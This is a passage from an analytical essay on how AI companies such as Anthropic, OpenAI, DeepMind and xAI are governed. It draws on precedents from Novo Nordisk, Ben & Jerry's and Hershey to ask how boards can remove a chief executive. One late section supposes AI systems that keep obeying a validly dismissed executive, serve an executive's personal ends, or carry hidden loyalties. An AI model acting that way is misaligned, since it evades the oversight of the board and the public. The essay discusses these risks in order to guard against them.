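The trust's slowness is harder to excuse. It took almost two years after its first appointment to reach a majority, held that majority for less than six weeks, and five months later still had not replaced Kreps. A good search takes time, and a company worth over a trillion dollars needs directors with few conflicts of interest, which may rule out many of the people who understand AI best. But Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the trust was about to start sharing power with a founder share that could not have an empty seat. loops thought the trust should "really get on" with finding a replacement.

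Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's current membership partly supports his view. The registration statement says that the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees is best known for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. They could recognise a chief executive who lied about money or ignored the board, but might find it harder to judge a chief executive's claim that a new model was safe enough to train its own successor. For that, they would need advisers who did not depend on the chief executive.

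Experience outside AI could still help the trustees dismiss a leader. Bernanke, for example, made very unpopular decisions during the 2008 financial crisis under scrutiny from politicians and investors. If most of the staff were threatening to leave, the trustees might need that sort of nerve more than technical knowledge.

It is also unclear who could make reluctant trustees act. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If the trustees ignored evidence against the chief executive, those entitled to go to court would be the company he runs and investors who might be very satisfied with his leadership.

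On paper, the trust could bring about a leader's dismissal with four loyal directors, even if the founders, public investors and Anthropic's largest business partners all opposed it. But it would need all four votes if every director voted, and the founders' allies can ask employees to protect a founder.

### What the trust has done

Almost all of the trust's known actions are appointments of directors and new trustees. It also wrote the two-page commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. If the trust lost confidence in the chief executive, it could use the commentary to tell the public, provided the company let it write freely.

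Popular AI notes that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions, but this probably refers to its indirect influence. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the plan.

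Those notices could reveal that a leader was about to hand over a powerful model to another company. They would be less likely to reveal that a leader was changing how Anthropic trained or supervised its models internally, because such changes need not involve a transfer. To learn of those changes, the trustees would have to rely on the Class T directors, two of whom, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Both have careers outside AI, and Narasimhan runs another large company.

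No trustee or Class T director is publicly known to have tried to remove an Anthropic executive. There is also no known case of the trust removing one of its own directors or of the employees voting on one. The Amodeis have led the company since they helped found it in 2021, and the trust has never publicly opposed them.

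## How have mission-bound boards and owners fared in other companies?

Nobody has yet tested Anthropic's trust against the company's founders, but foundations, trusts and independent boards elsewhere have been through similar disputes. The side with voting control usually won, although the Hershey Trust had to back down despite holding more than three-quarters of the votes. Most of the disputes were about drug sales, ice cream or factory jobs, and none required the overseer to judge whether a leader cared about human survival. These cases are therefore better evidence of whether an overseer can win a dispute than of whether it can detect a leader's hidden aims.

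### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. Through its investment company, Novo Holdings, the foundation owns a little over a quarter of the shares but has about three-quarters of the votes, because most of its shares carry extra votes.

Wegovy sales were disappointing in 2025, and Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August to revive them. The Foundation then disagreed with Novo Nordisk's directors over who should sit on the board. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. The chairman, Helge Lund, said it had "not been possible to reach a common understanding" (Fierce Pharma,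 *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*).

On October 21 the company announced that Lund and six other directors would leave. The five who would stay were the head of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees, according to Deccan Herald. On November 14, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to replace Lund (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The seven directors stepped down rather than make the Foundation outvote them in public, in a vote they would have lost.

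This is the most encouraging precedent for the OpenAI Foundation, which also appoints the directors of a much larger commercial company. It shows that a foundation can replace most of a board in less than a month when it controls the votes and has a clear aim.

But the Novo Nordisk Foundation had commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) described a dispute over the pace of change, and BioSpace reported that the Foundation called for more aggressive measures to revive the company. Anyone could see the poor sales in the accounts, and other investors wanted them to improve too. The Foundation also supported the new chief executive, whose plans Sørensen praised. A foundation dismissing a very successful chief executive over his aims would have to act against the financial interests of almost everybody involved, including its own.

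Sørensen also chaired the Foundation, so he now leads both the company's board and the body that is supposed to judge it. This should help them agree quickly, but if the new strategy fails, he will have to assess a plan he helped oversee. OpenAI has a similar problem because nine people sit on both of its boards.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the founders insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its reputation, according to the company's account of the merger agreement in Fortune (2022). This mission-bound board had no controlling vote. Its authority rested on a contract, while Unilever owned the shares and received the profits.

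Unilever and Ben & Jerry's fell out in 2021 over Ben & Jerry's decision to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever's investors were unhappy, and in 2022 Unilever arranged to sell the Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the deal. The two sides settled later that year, but Unilever did sell the business (Fortune, 2025).

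In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, accusing it of silencing the company's attempts to speak out about Palestinians. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, Dave Stever, because he supported the company's activism. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. If the allegation is true, the owner dismissed a chief executive for supporting the mission, and the board that was supposed to protect the mission could not prevent it.

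Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Ben & Jerry's then got new bylaws that limited directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

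BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) gives both sides' explanations. The former directors describe a purge that they say included an "integrity investigation" into Mittal that autumn, while Unilever says it lawfully applied governance rules. Term limits are an ordinary rule, and a board whose members never leave can become stale or self-important. It is harder to see an innocent reason for counting years already served when doing so disqualified directors who were suing the owner.

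The companies said that the board had to change to "ensure the longevity of the social mission". Mittal called this "inverted logic", because the founders had created the independent board for that purpose (Food Manufacture's *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry’s chair* (2026)). She has also sued both companies for defamation. Magnum told The Jerusalem Post that her claims were unfounded.

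In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' main lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can sue on their own behalf over $4.5 million that Unilever allegedly failed to pay under the 2022 settlement (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Magnum welcomed the ruling (Mishra (2026), *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*). If the directors win on the eligibility rules, some of the old directors might return to the board, but they have already been off it for most of a year.

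The overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic are in a stronger position than the independent board of Ben & Jerry's because they hold special stock that elects directors. If that board had owned such stock, a bylaw about its directors' terms would not have mattered much. But some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on a contract, including the Safety and Security Committee's right to approve certain decisions. If the company broke that contract, someone would need the right to enforce it in court. Twenty-six years after the founders of Ben & Jerry's negotiated their protections, its directors learned that they lacked such a right.

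### The Hershey Trust's abandoned sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust had far more power than the Ben & Jerry's board. It existed to fund a boarding school for needy children, and it owned about 30% of the Hershey chocolate company's shares and controlled more than 75% of the votes. In 2002 its trustees decided to sell its controlling stake because more than half of the school's money depended on a single company. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reconstructed what happened almost day by day.

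When the news came out on July 25, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. Its chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees about the plan with tears in his eyes and said publicly that he disagreed with it. People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close the factory, and they organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale".

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, supervised the state's charities and was running for governor. His office had earlier urged the trust to diversify its investments, but he now asked a court to stop the sale, which his Democratic opponent also opposed. On September 4, six weeks after the news broke, a judge temporarily blocked any sale. Legal experts expected an appeals court to overturn the order, but the trustees abandoned the sale that month. The share price fell to $65.

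The two sides disagreed about what the mission was. Fisher argued that the public at large is the "ultimate beneficiary" of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its particular purpose. The purpose of their trust was the school, and the deed did not require them to protect jobs or keep the company. They seem to have had the better reading of the deed, but an elected official and most of a town opposed them. "The benefit of humanity" is a much vaguer purpose than that of Hershey's trust, and it would make it much easier for a politician to argue that an AI company's overseers had misunderstood their mission.

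Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of the dispute by comparing changes in Hershey's share price with those expected from ordinary market movements. The announcement raised the company's value by more than 25% beyond what was expected, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion and the trust about $850 million, roughly 15% of the trust's assets.

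Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees as well as Fisher. They argue that the prospect of a new owner should not have raised the share price so much if the trustees had been using their votes to make Hershey's managers run the company well. This may be too harsh, because buyers often pay extra to control even a well-run company. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trustees were forgoing money whatever the reason for the jump. But their study covers one company over one summer, and it measures lost money rather than neglect of the mission.

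Any controlling trust can leave a company's managers unsupervised. Hershey's managers did not have to fear a takeover, since nobody could buy control without the trustees' consent. If the trustees were also passive, nobody was supervising the managers. The same could happen at OpenAI or Anthropic, where special stock protects the company from hostile investors and would also protect a bad leader whom the overseers had failed to notice.

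Fisher's intervention could be a warning to the OpenAI Foundation, which answers to the attorneys general of two states. If its directors dismissed a popular chief executive and thousands of Californians stood to lose jobs or savings, an attorney general facing an election might take the chief executive's side. However, Fisher had time to go to court because selling a company takes months, whereas a board can dismiss someone in an afternoon. An attorney general could then only try to reverse the decision, and courts are reluctant to force an organisation to employ a particular leader.

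### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind tried to get independent governance several years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed in their present forms. Google bought the London AI laboratory in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. Before the sale, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", according to a person familiar with the deal, cited by 9to5Google from the magazine *1843*. The agreement would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

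On paper, the board would have more power than any overseer at OpenAI or Anthropic, since it would control the technology itself instead of choosing who runs the company. But DeepMind would not name the members, and there is no public record of any decision they made. The board was rumoured to include all three founders. If so, it might have protected the technology from Google and Larry Page, but it would have been a poor check on Demis Hassabis, the founder Musk feared most.

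Hassabis and his colleagues also tried to make DeepMind more independent of its owner. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group. Alphabet's executives refused because they thought AI was too strategically important and because DeepMind had no customers apart from Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that they planned to break away, but they never did. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge.

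Google owned and funded DeepMind. According to British company filings, DeepMind earned more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google. Hassabis could ask for independence or threaten to leave, but he had no votes and no other source of money on that scale. Google could also get its way without breaking the agreement, by declining to create the separate company and then reorganising the laboratory when it needed the staff for something else.

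In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind's daily operations, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), several engineers said they feared the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes a statement from Kavukcuoglu that the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change".

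He may well mean it, but if he stopped, it would be up to Google's executives and, above them, Alphabet's directors to replace him. Page and Sergey Brin can elect those directors with their extra votes. If Musk's account of Page's views is right, one of the two people with the most power over DeepMind thinks it would be fine for AI to outlive humanity. In that case, the safeguard DeepMind's founders negotiated would matter a great deal, and nobody outside Google can say whether it still exists.

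### Where a founder holds the votes

Some AI companies have no mission-bound overseer. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly three-fifths of the votes but a much smaller fraction of the shares. His control comes from dual-class stock, which typically gives founders 10 or 20 votes per share and ordinary investors one. Companies usually say this lets founders think about the long term, while critics say it makes founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026).

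Meta's directors have the usual legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but Zuckerberg could then vote them out and have a new board reappoint him. Because Meta is not a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors also have no stated public benefit to balance against the stockholders' interests. They could still object to a chief executive who wanted AI to replace people, since a company needs living customers, but they would be acting on the stockholders' behalf and against the wishes of the stockholder with the most votes.

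Elon Musk has stronger protection at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, said that he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the company's planned stock market listing. Other calculations range from 79%, in Fortune (2026), to 88.4%, all well over half. His Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, also elect a majority of the directors.

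Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to the part of the filing quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. Musk holds most of those shares, so he can't be removed without his own vote, even if every other director wants him gone. Meta's directors, by contrast, could dismiss Zuckerberg, though only for a few days.

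The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to this in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It pointed out that Class B holders would choose 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed, and asked for the arrangement to end within seven years. It also objected to limits on lawsuits. Stockholders would need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, and they would have to take most disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration, with no jury and no class actions.

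SpaceX planned to sell about $75 billion of stock, so that 3% would cost $2.25 billion for the new shares alone, and more once older shares are counted. In a listed Delaware PBC, by contrast, $2 million of stock can be enough to bring a case about the mission.

xAI did have a public mission for a while. Musk incorporated it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, committed to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules were in one way stricter than Delaware's, because an outsider had to assess the company's compliance every year, as The Decoder reported at the time. In May 2024 xAI dropped the status without announcing it, and the change came to light only the following year (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarises the state's records). Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

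xAI's public purpose lasted only about a year, and no independent body had the power to keep it. Dropping it does not prove that Musk's aims had changed. Companies sometimes give up benefit corporation status to save paperwork or simplify a merger, and benefit corporations have rarely had much trouble satisfying the rules. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist partly to make it harder to drop a public purpose.

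Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and there is no sign that he holds a succession view. But SpaceX's structure would protect him just as well if he did. His co-founders at OpenAI refused him this sort of control in 2017 because they thought a person's intentions might change. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, but they cannot use it to elect most of the board.

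The remaining checks on Musk and Zuckerberg come from outside the boardroom. Governments can regulate them or cancel contracts, courts can punish them for breaking the law, and their best researchers can resign. These are real constraints, especially the last, since even a founder with 82% of the votes cannot train a model alone. But governments and courts mostly react to what a company has done. Researchers might learn of a founder's aims sooner, yet they could only resign, and less worried colleagues could continue the work.

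### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Boards seldom fire chief executives, even when no founder can stop them. The finance professor Lucian Taylor reported in 2010 that large American companies had fired only about 2% of their chief executives a year. At that rate, a chief executive would have roughly an 18% chance of being fired within ten years. Taylor could explain such a low rate in his model only if directors acted as though firing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that amount to chief executives' entrenchment rather than to the real cost of replacing them.

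Founders of young companies lose their jobs much more often. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter still held the job when it went public. Most of those who left the job had not wanted to. Being a founder evidently gives little protection by itself. Wasserman's founders had typically given up votes and board seats in return for investors' money, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk kept theirs.

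His figures do not apply well to the leaders of large AI companies. Investors often replace a start-up's founder because the company has outgrown an inventor with no management experience. Altman and Amodei are already past that stage, and their investors tend to see them as a reason to invest.

There is less research on companies owned by foundations. A 2018 study by Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies of this kind replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Foundations may replace managers less often because they are patient and choose good ones, or because they are slow to notice bad ones. Hershey's trustees seem to fit the second explanation. Under either explanation, a typical foundation is unlikely to act as decisively as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025.

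Most of the dismissals in these studies probably followed poor results or a quarrel over strategy. But a leader with a succession view could be making the company richer every year. An overseer would then have to act without the falling sales that helped the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and there seems to be no research on how often boards have acted against a leader whose company was doing well.

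## What would make a justified removal last?

A dismissal lasts if the company can keep working without its old leader and nobody powerful has both the means and a strong reason to bring that leader back. OpenAI's directors could count on neither condition in November 2023. Most of the remedies below address one weakness from that week, and several would probably not have saved the dismissal.

### A prepared successor

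The directors gave Mira Murati an evening's notice that she would be running OpenAI, and by Sunday she was trying to rehire Altman. Institute of Directors NZ's *Initial lessons from the OpenAI saga* recommends keeping an up-to-date succession plan for directors as well as the chief executive, but concedes that even the best one might not have protected OpenAI. That doubt is reasonable because Murati, as chief technology officer, was an obvious choice for any plan, which might well have produced the same interim chief executive and the same result.

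Every year, a board could ask the chief executive's most likely successor whether they would take over after a dismissal and defend it to the staff, if the directors showed them good evidence. If the board asked this under every chief executive, the question would not reveal that it was planning a dismissal. If the candidate said no, the board would know to look for someone else while it still had time.

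The successor should also not be the main witness against the dismissed leader. Murati supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and then became interim CEO. Ambition probably doesn't explain her complaints, since she wanted Altman to stay, but a dismissed leader's supporters would use such a coincidence to discredit the removal.

Chief executives usually choose their own deputies, so a leader who believes AI should replace humanity may have promoted people who agree. The directors would need to question an internal successor about this belief as carefully as they would question an outsider.

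### Lawyers and a spokesperson for the board

During the weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI told its employees that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, not "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" (Fortune, 2023). But the directors had been considering allegations of repeated lying. A spokesperson who worked only for the board, on a budget the chief executive could not cut, could have responded the same day.

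Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, similarly expects the teams that AI companies set up to protect the public to be largely ineffective unless they are independent.

Directors need their own lawyers for the same reason. During the crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). Kwon's claim was doubtful for directors of a nonprofit, but a director without independent advice might have believed it.

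Sutskever told the jury that the directors had accepted poor legal advice, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A board would do better to choose its lawyers before a dispute arises, when it has time to find some who have handled a contested dismissal. But even excellent lawyers could only have confirmed that the directors were allowed to fire Altman, which nobody seriously disputed.

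### A written statement of reasons

Satya Nadella testified that the phrase "not consistently candid" "just didn't sort of suffice". He thought the directors could have told him what "the incidents" were, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, Reuters reported, so they had plenty of material. Without exposing Murati, they could have listed a page of incidents they knew about first-hand, such as the opinion that Altman wrongly attributed to McCauley.

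Directors should write the statement before they vote. A false accusation could lead to a defamation lawsuit, so they would have to separate what they could prove from what they had only been told. They could also put something specific to the chief executive, for example by suspending him or her on full pay, handing over the statement and allowing a week for a reply. This would avoid WilmerHale's criticism that Altman never got a chance to answer. But the chief executive's supporters could use that week to organise, and the board would have to withdraw the chief executive's access to the company's systems in the meantime.

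A statement would probably have had less effect on Microsoft than on undecided employees, because Microsoft wanted to keep the researchers whether or not Altman had lied.

### Staff shares that don't depend on one leader

Altman's dismissal endangered a share sale that employees expected to make them a lot of money. In the earlier example of an employee with $2 million of shares, signing the letter paid off if the chance that Microsoft would match the shares was above 20%. Now suppose that OpenAI had arranged for a buyer to take half of every employee's shares at the old price, regardless of who was chief executive. An employee who stayed would get $1 million from the sale and keep shares worth $200,000. An employee who left for Microsoft would miss the sale, so signing the letter would pay off only if the chance of a match was above 60%.

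The guarantee has this effect only if employees must stay to benefit from it. If they could sell half their shares and then leave, they would have the first $1 million either way, and the threshold would go back to 20%.

With 770 employees, the buyer in this example would have to find $770 million when the company looked least stable. Few investors would promise that without a discount or a right to withdraw, and a right to withdraw would recreate the original problem by letting the buyer cancel the sale. A stock market listing solves part of this problem, because employees can sell to the public once any restrictions on their shares expire, and no single investor can cancel the sale. The share price would still fall if the market disliked the dismissal. A company could further reduce employees' exposure to the share price by paying them more in cash, which is simple but expensive.

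None of this would have affected the employees who resigned on the first night out of loyalty.

### Contracts that survive a change of chief executive

A supplier could promise to keep providing computing power on the same terms no matter who runs the company. This would remove a serious threat, but in 2023 it was Microsoft's offers to hire OpenAI's staff that undermined the board's removal of Sam Altman. A clause forbidding a partner to hire the company's staff would prevent such offers, but it might well be unenforceable. California law voids most restrictions on changing jobs, and American competition authorities have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's workers. The clause would also restrict employees who had good reasons to leave.

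Nadella mainly complained about the lack of warning. "Surprises are bad", he said that Monday (Fortune 2023), and at the trial he said a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News. A contract could give a major partner a few hours' confidential notice in return for a firm commitment to continue supplying the company. The directors would risk the partner warning the chief executive. But surprising Microsoft did not reduce its influence, and after Altman returned it gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board, as Fried and Reiter note.

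OpenAI told everyone who invested in its commercial arm that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission took precedence over profit. Investors accepted that they might lose everything, but the terms did not bar them from trying to protect their money, and Thrive Capital and others campaigned for Altman's return. A stronger contract would require investors to pay money they had already promised even if the chief executive changed. They could still refuse to invest in the next round, which matters a lot to a company that needs billions of dollars more every year or two.

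### Advance notice to a regulator

The attorneys general's conditions do not require OpenAI to warn them before it dismisses a chief executive. A further condition could require the directors to give one attorney general their statement of reasons and evidence, in confidence, two days before the vote. In 2023 no public official could tell the staff whether the directors had any evidence. With notice, an official could have confirmed that they did and ordered the company to preserve its records, without taking a side.

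The official might also have asked which of Sutskever's claims anybody had checked. Checking the rest would have improved the case against Altman, or taken long enough for him to find out about it.

Notifying the attorney general should not give that official a veto, because he or she may have other priorities. The attorney general who opposed the Hershey sale, for example, was running for governor at the time. Notice would also do little to prevent a walkout, since an employee with $2 million at stake is unlikely to stay just because the attorney general has been notified.

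### Toner and McCauley's case for outside regulation

Six months after leaving OpenAI's board, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*).

Former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley treated OpenAI as the most favourable case for self-governance, because a nonprofit with a public mission controlled it. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but "unfortunately it didn't work." They concluded that governments must start building effective regulation now.

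The argument depends on whether OpenAI was the most favourable case. Its legal structure was unusually strong, but its board had lost three members and had no willing successor, and OpenAI relied on one company for computing power. Better-prepared directors might have done better. Toner and McCauley also had a reason to blame the system instead of their own handling of the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who replaced them, rejected their account. But a more experienced board would still have faced employees and a business partner with the same financial interests.

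Fried and Reiter are more sceptical of mission-bound boards than Toner and McCauley are, but they offer what may be a better argument for regulation. If only one or two companies have such boards, other companies will take whatever profitable opportunities those boards turn down, whereas a law can bind every company. A legal requirement for safety reviews would also have made Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff less damaging. The staff could escape the nonprofit's authority by moving to Microsoft, but the requirement would have applied there too.

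The usual reply is that governments are slow and know less than the companies. Directors can question an engineer and vote the same day, while a legislature may need years to pass a law about a technology that has changed by the time the law takes effect. Fried and Reiter accept that government's ability to regulate AI is limited. IAI News' *We need to democratize AI* complains of the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation", but also finds it alarming that four barely accountable directors could decide so much.

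A government may also want something that conflicts with the mission. In 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, finds it troubling that a private company apparently cared more about ethical limits than the state did. She still wants democracies to build institutions to oversee AI. The dispute is consistent with that view, but it suggests that a regulator needs some independence from the departments that buy AI.

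Boards and regulators could make each other more effective. A regulator can set rules for conduct, compel the company to produce documents and protect witnesses. It should be much more reluctant to judge a chief executive's beliefs, because a government that could remove business leaders for their opinions would itself be dangerous. A board can make that judgement and act on it quickly. If directors suspected their chief executive but had no proof, they could ask the regulator to examine the release records. If the regulator then found publicly that the chief executive had misreported a safety review, the board would have grounds for dismissal that employees could not easily attribute to jealousy.

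Governments could also change the incentives. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) ask what governments could do to help nonprofit structures balance innovation with safety. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita suggests trying to make AI safety profitable, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). If a government preferred well-overseen companies when it bought AI, it would help such structures a little and make safety a little more profitable.

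### What happens when AI does the work

OpenAI's employees could defeat the board because the company could not operate without them. Companies will depend less on their employees as AI does more of the work. Suppose that AI did 90% of a company's work and that 97% of the staff resigned, about the share that signed the letter in 2023. The company would immediately lose just under 10% of its labour, rather than the 97% it would lose if people did all the work. The real loss could be larger, since the remaining human work might include supervising the AI, but the threat to resign would still be much weaker.

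Research on AI and concentrated power makes the same point about whole societies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could end this. *Embodied AI* (2025) predicts that robots will make employers less dependent on human workers and less responsive to their needs. These are forecasts, and neither concerns a boardroom dispute, but there too, people who can withhold their work have some influence over whoever needs it.

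Automation could help a board make a removal last, because the directors would need fewer people's consent. If they controlled the models, the computing accounts and the money, they could dismiss a popular leader on Friday and have the company working normally on Monday, even if the staff objected. A competitor that hired staff who left would also gain less.

The chief executive usually controls the company's AI systems from day to day. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins using it for personal ends. If AI systems did most of the company's work and obeyed that executive, they might continue to obey after the board voted for dismissal. There would also be fewer human employees to warn the directors beforehand or refuse the executive's orders.

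Automation would especially benefit a leader with a succession view, because employees who want humans to survive are the most likely to object. At a company such as SpaceX, where nobody can dismiss the founder, it would also weaken one of the few remaining checks on him.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that companies should hand work over to AIs that follow the law and the company's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, rather than to AIs that simply follow the chief executive's commands. Such systems would stop taking orders from a chief executive whom the board had validly dismissed. This is only a partial answer, because both sides might claim to have the valid vote, and somebody has to train the systems and check that they have no hidden loyalty. The directors would gain very little from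 such systems if that person reported only to the chief executive.

A supplier of computing power could shut down most of a highly automated company's workforce, so contracts with suppliers would matter more than staff shares. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that investors may find it most profitable to pool their capital and delegate decisions to a few people or AI agents focused on returns. A board that dismissed a leader for the sake of the mission would then face fewer but more powerful opponents.

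### When the overseers are wrong

All these remedies would also protect a board that dismissed a good leader. Fried and Reiter call mission-bound overseers "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them if they misjudge their mission. They argue that these overseers can do too much as well as too little. During the dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in the occupied West Bank, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The Israeli licensee ended up with the right to sell the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati eventually left and founded competitors.

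The evidence covers only two cases, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. In both cases, the mission suffered largely because the overseers lost, which is as much a reason to help overseers win as to weaken them. But the overseers' critics are right that winning would be worse if the overseers were mistaken.

The trustees could also diverge from the mission. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If most of a self-selecting group came to hold a succession view, they could appoint people who agreed with them and dismiss any chief executive who did not. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) asks who would have the power and a good reason to stop them.

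Anthropic's stockholders can end its trust, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they would use this power if humanity were really in danger. But stockholders might not recognise the danger if the company was doing well and the trustees' evidence was confidential. With a reported threshold of 85%, the power is probably useful only against trustees who have alienated almost all stockholders.

Each remedy would therefore need some way to correct the people using it:

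| Remedy | How overseers could misuse it | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared successor | They install an ally | The appointment ends after 90 days unless a separate body confirms it |
| Board's own lawyers and spokesperson | They spend company money defending their mistakes | An outside reviewer can see the bills and the advice |
| Statement of reasons | They publish one-sided accusations | The leader can publish a reply, and an investigator reports in writing |
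| Protected staff shares | They pay employees to accept a bad decision | Employees can object publicly or go to a regulator without losing the money |
| Lasting contracts | They bind a supplier to a company that has become dangerous | An arbitrator can quickly release the supplier on safety grounds |
| Notice to a regulator | They win over a friendly official | A court can review what the official does |

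An appeal can also reinstate a leader whom the board was right to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that a board makes 100 dismissals, 90 of them justified, and that an outside reviewer judges each case correctly 80% of the time. The reviewer would overturn eight of the ten mistaken dismissals but also 18 of the justified ones. If only half of the dismissals were justified, the reviewer would overturn 40 mistaken ones and ten justified ones. Appeals that can reinstate the leader are therefore most useful against a board that is often wrong, and may do harm if the board is usually right and knows more than the reviewer. A reviewer who arrives after the event will often know less than the directors did.

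It may be better to give a wrongly dismissed leader compensation and a published correction, and to replace the directors responsible. The new directors could then decide whether to rehire the leader. During the appeal, nobody, including the old chief executive, the successor and the directors, should be able to give an AI system powers that people could not take back.

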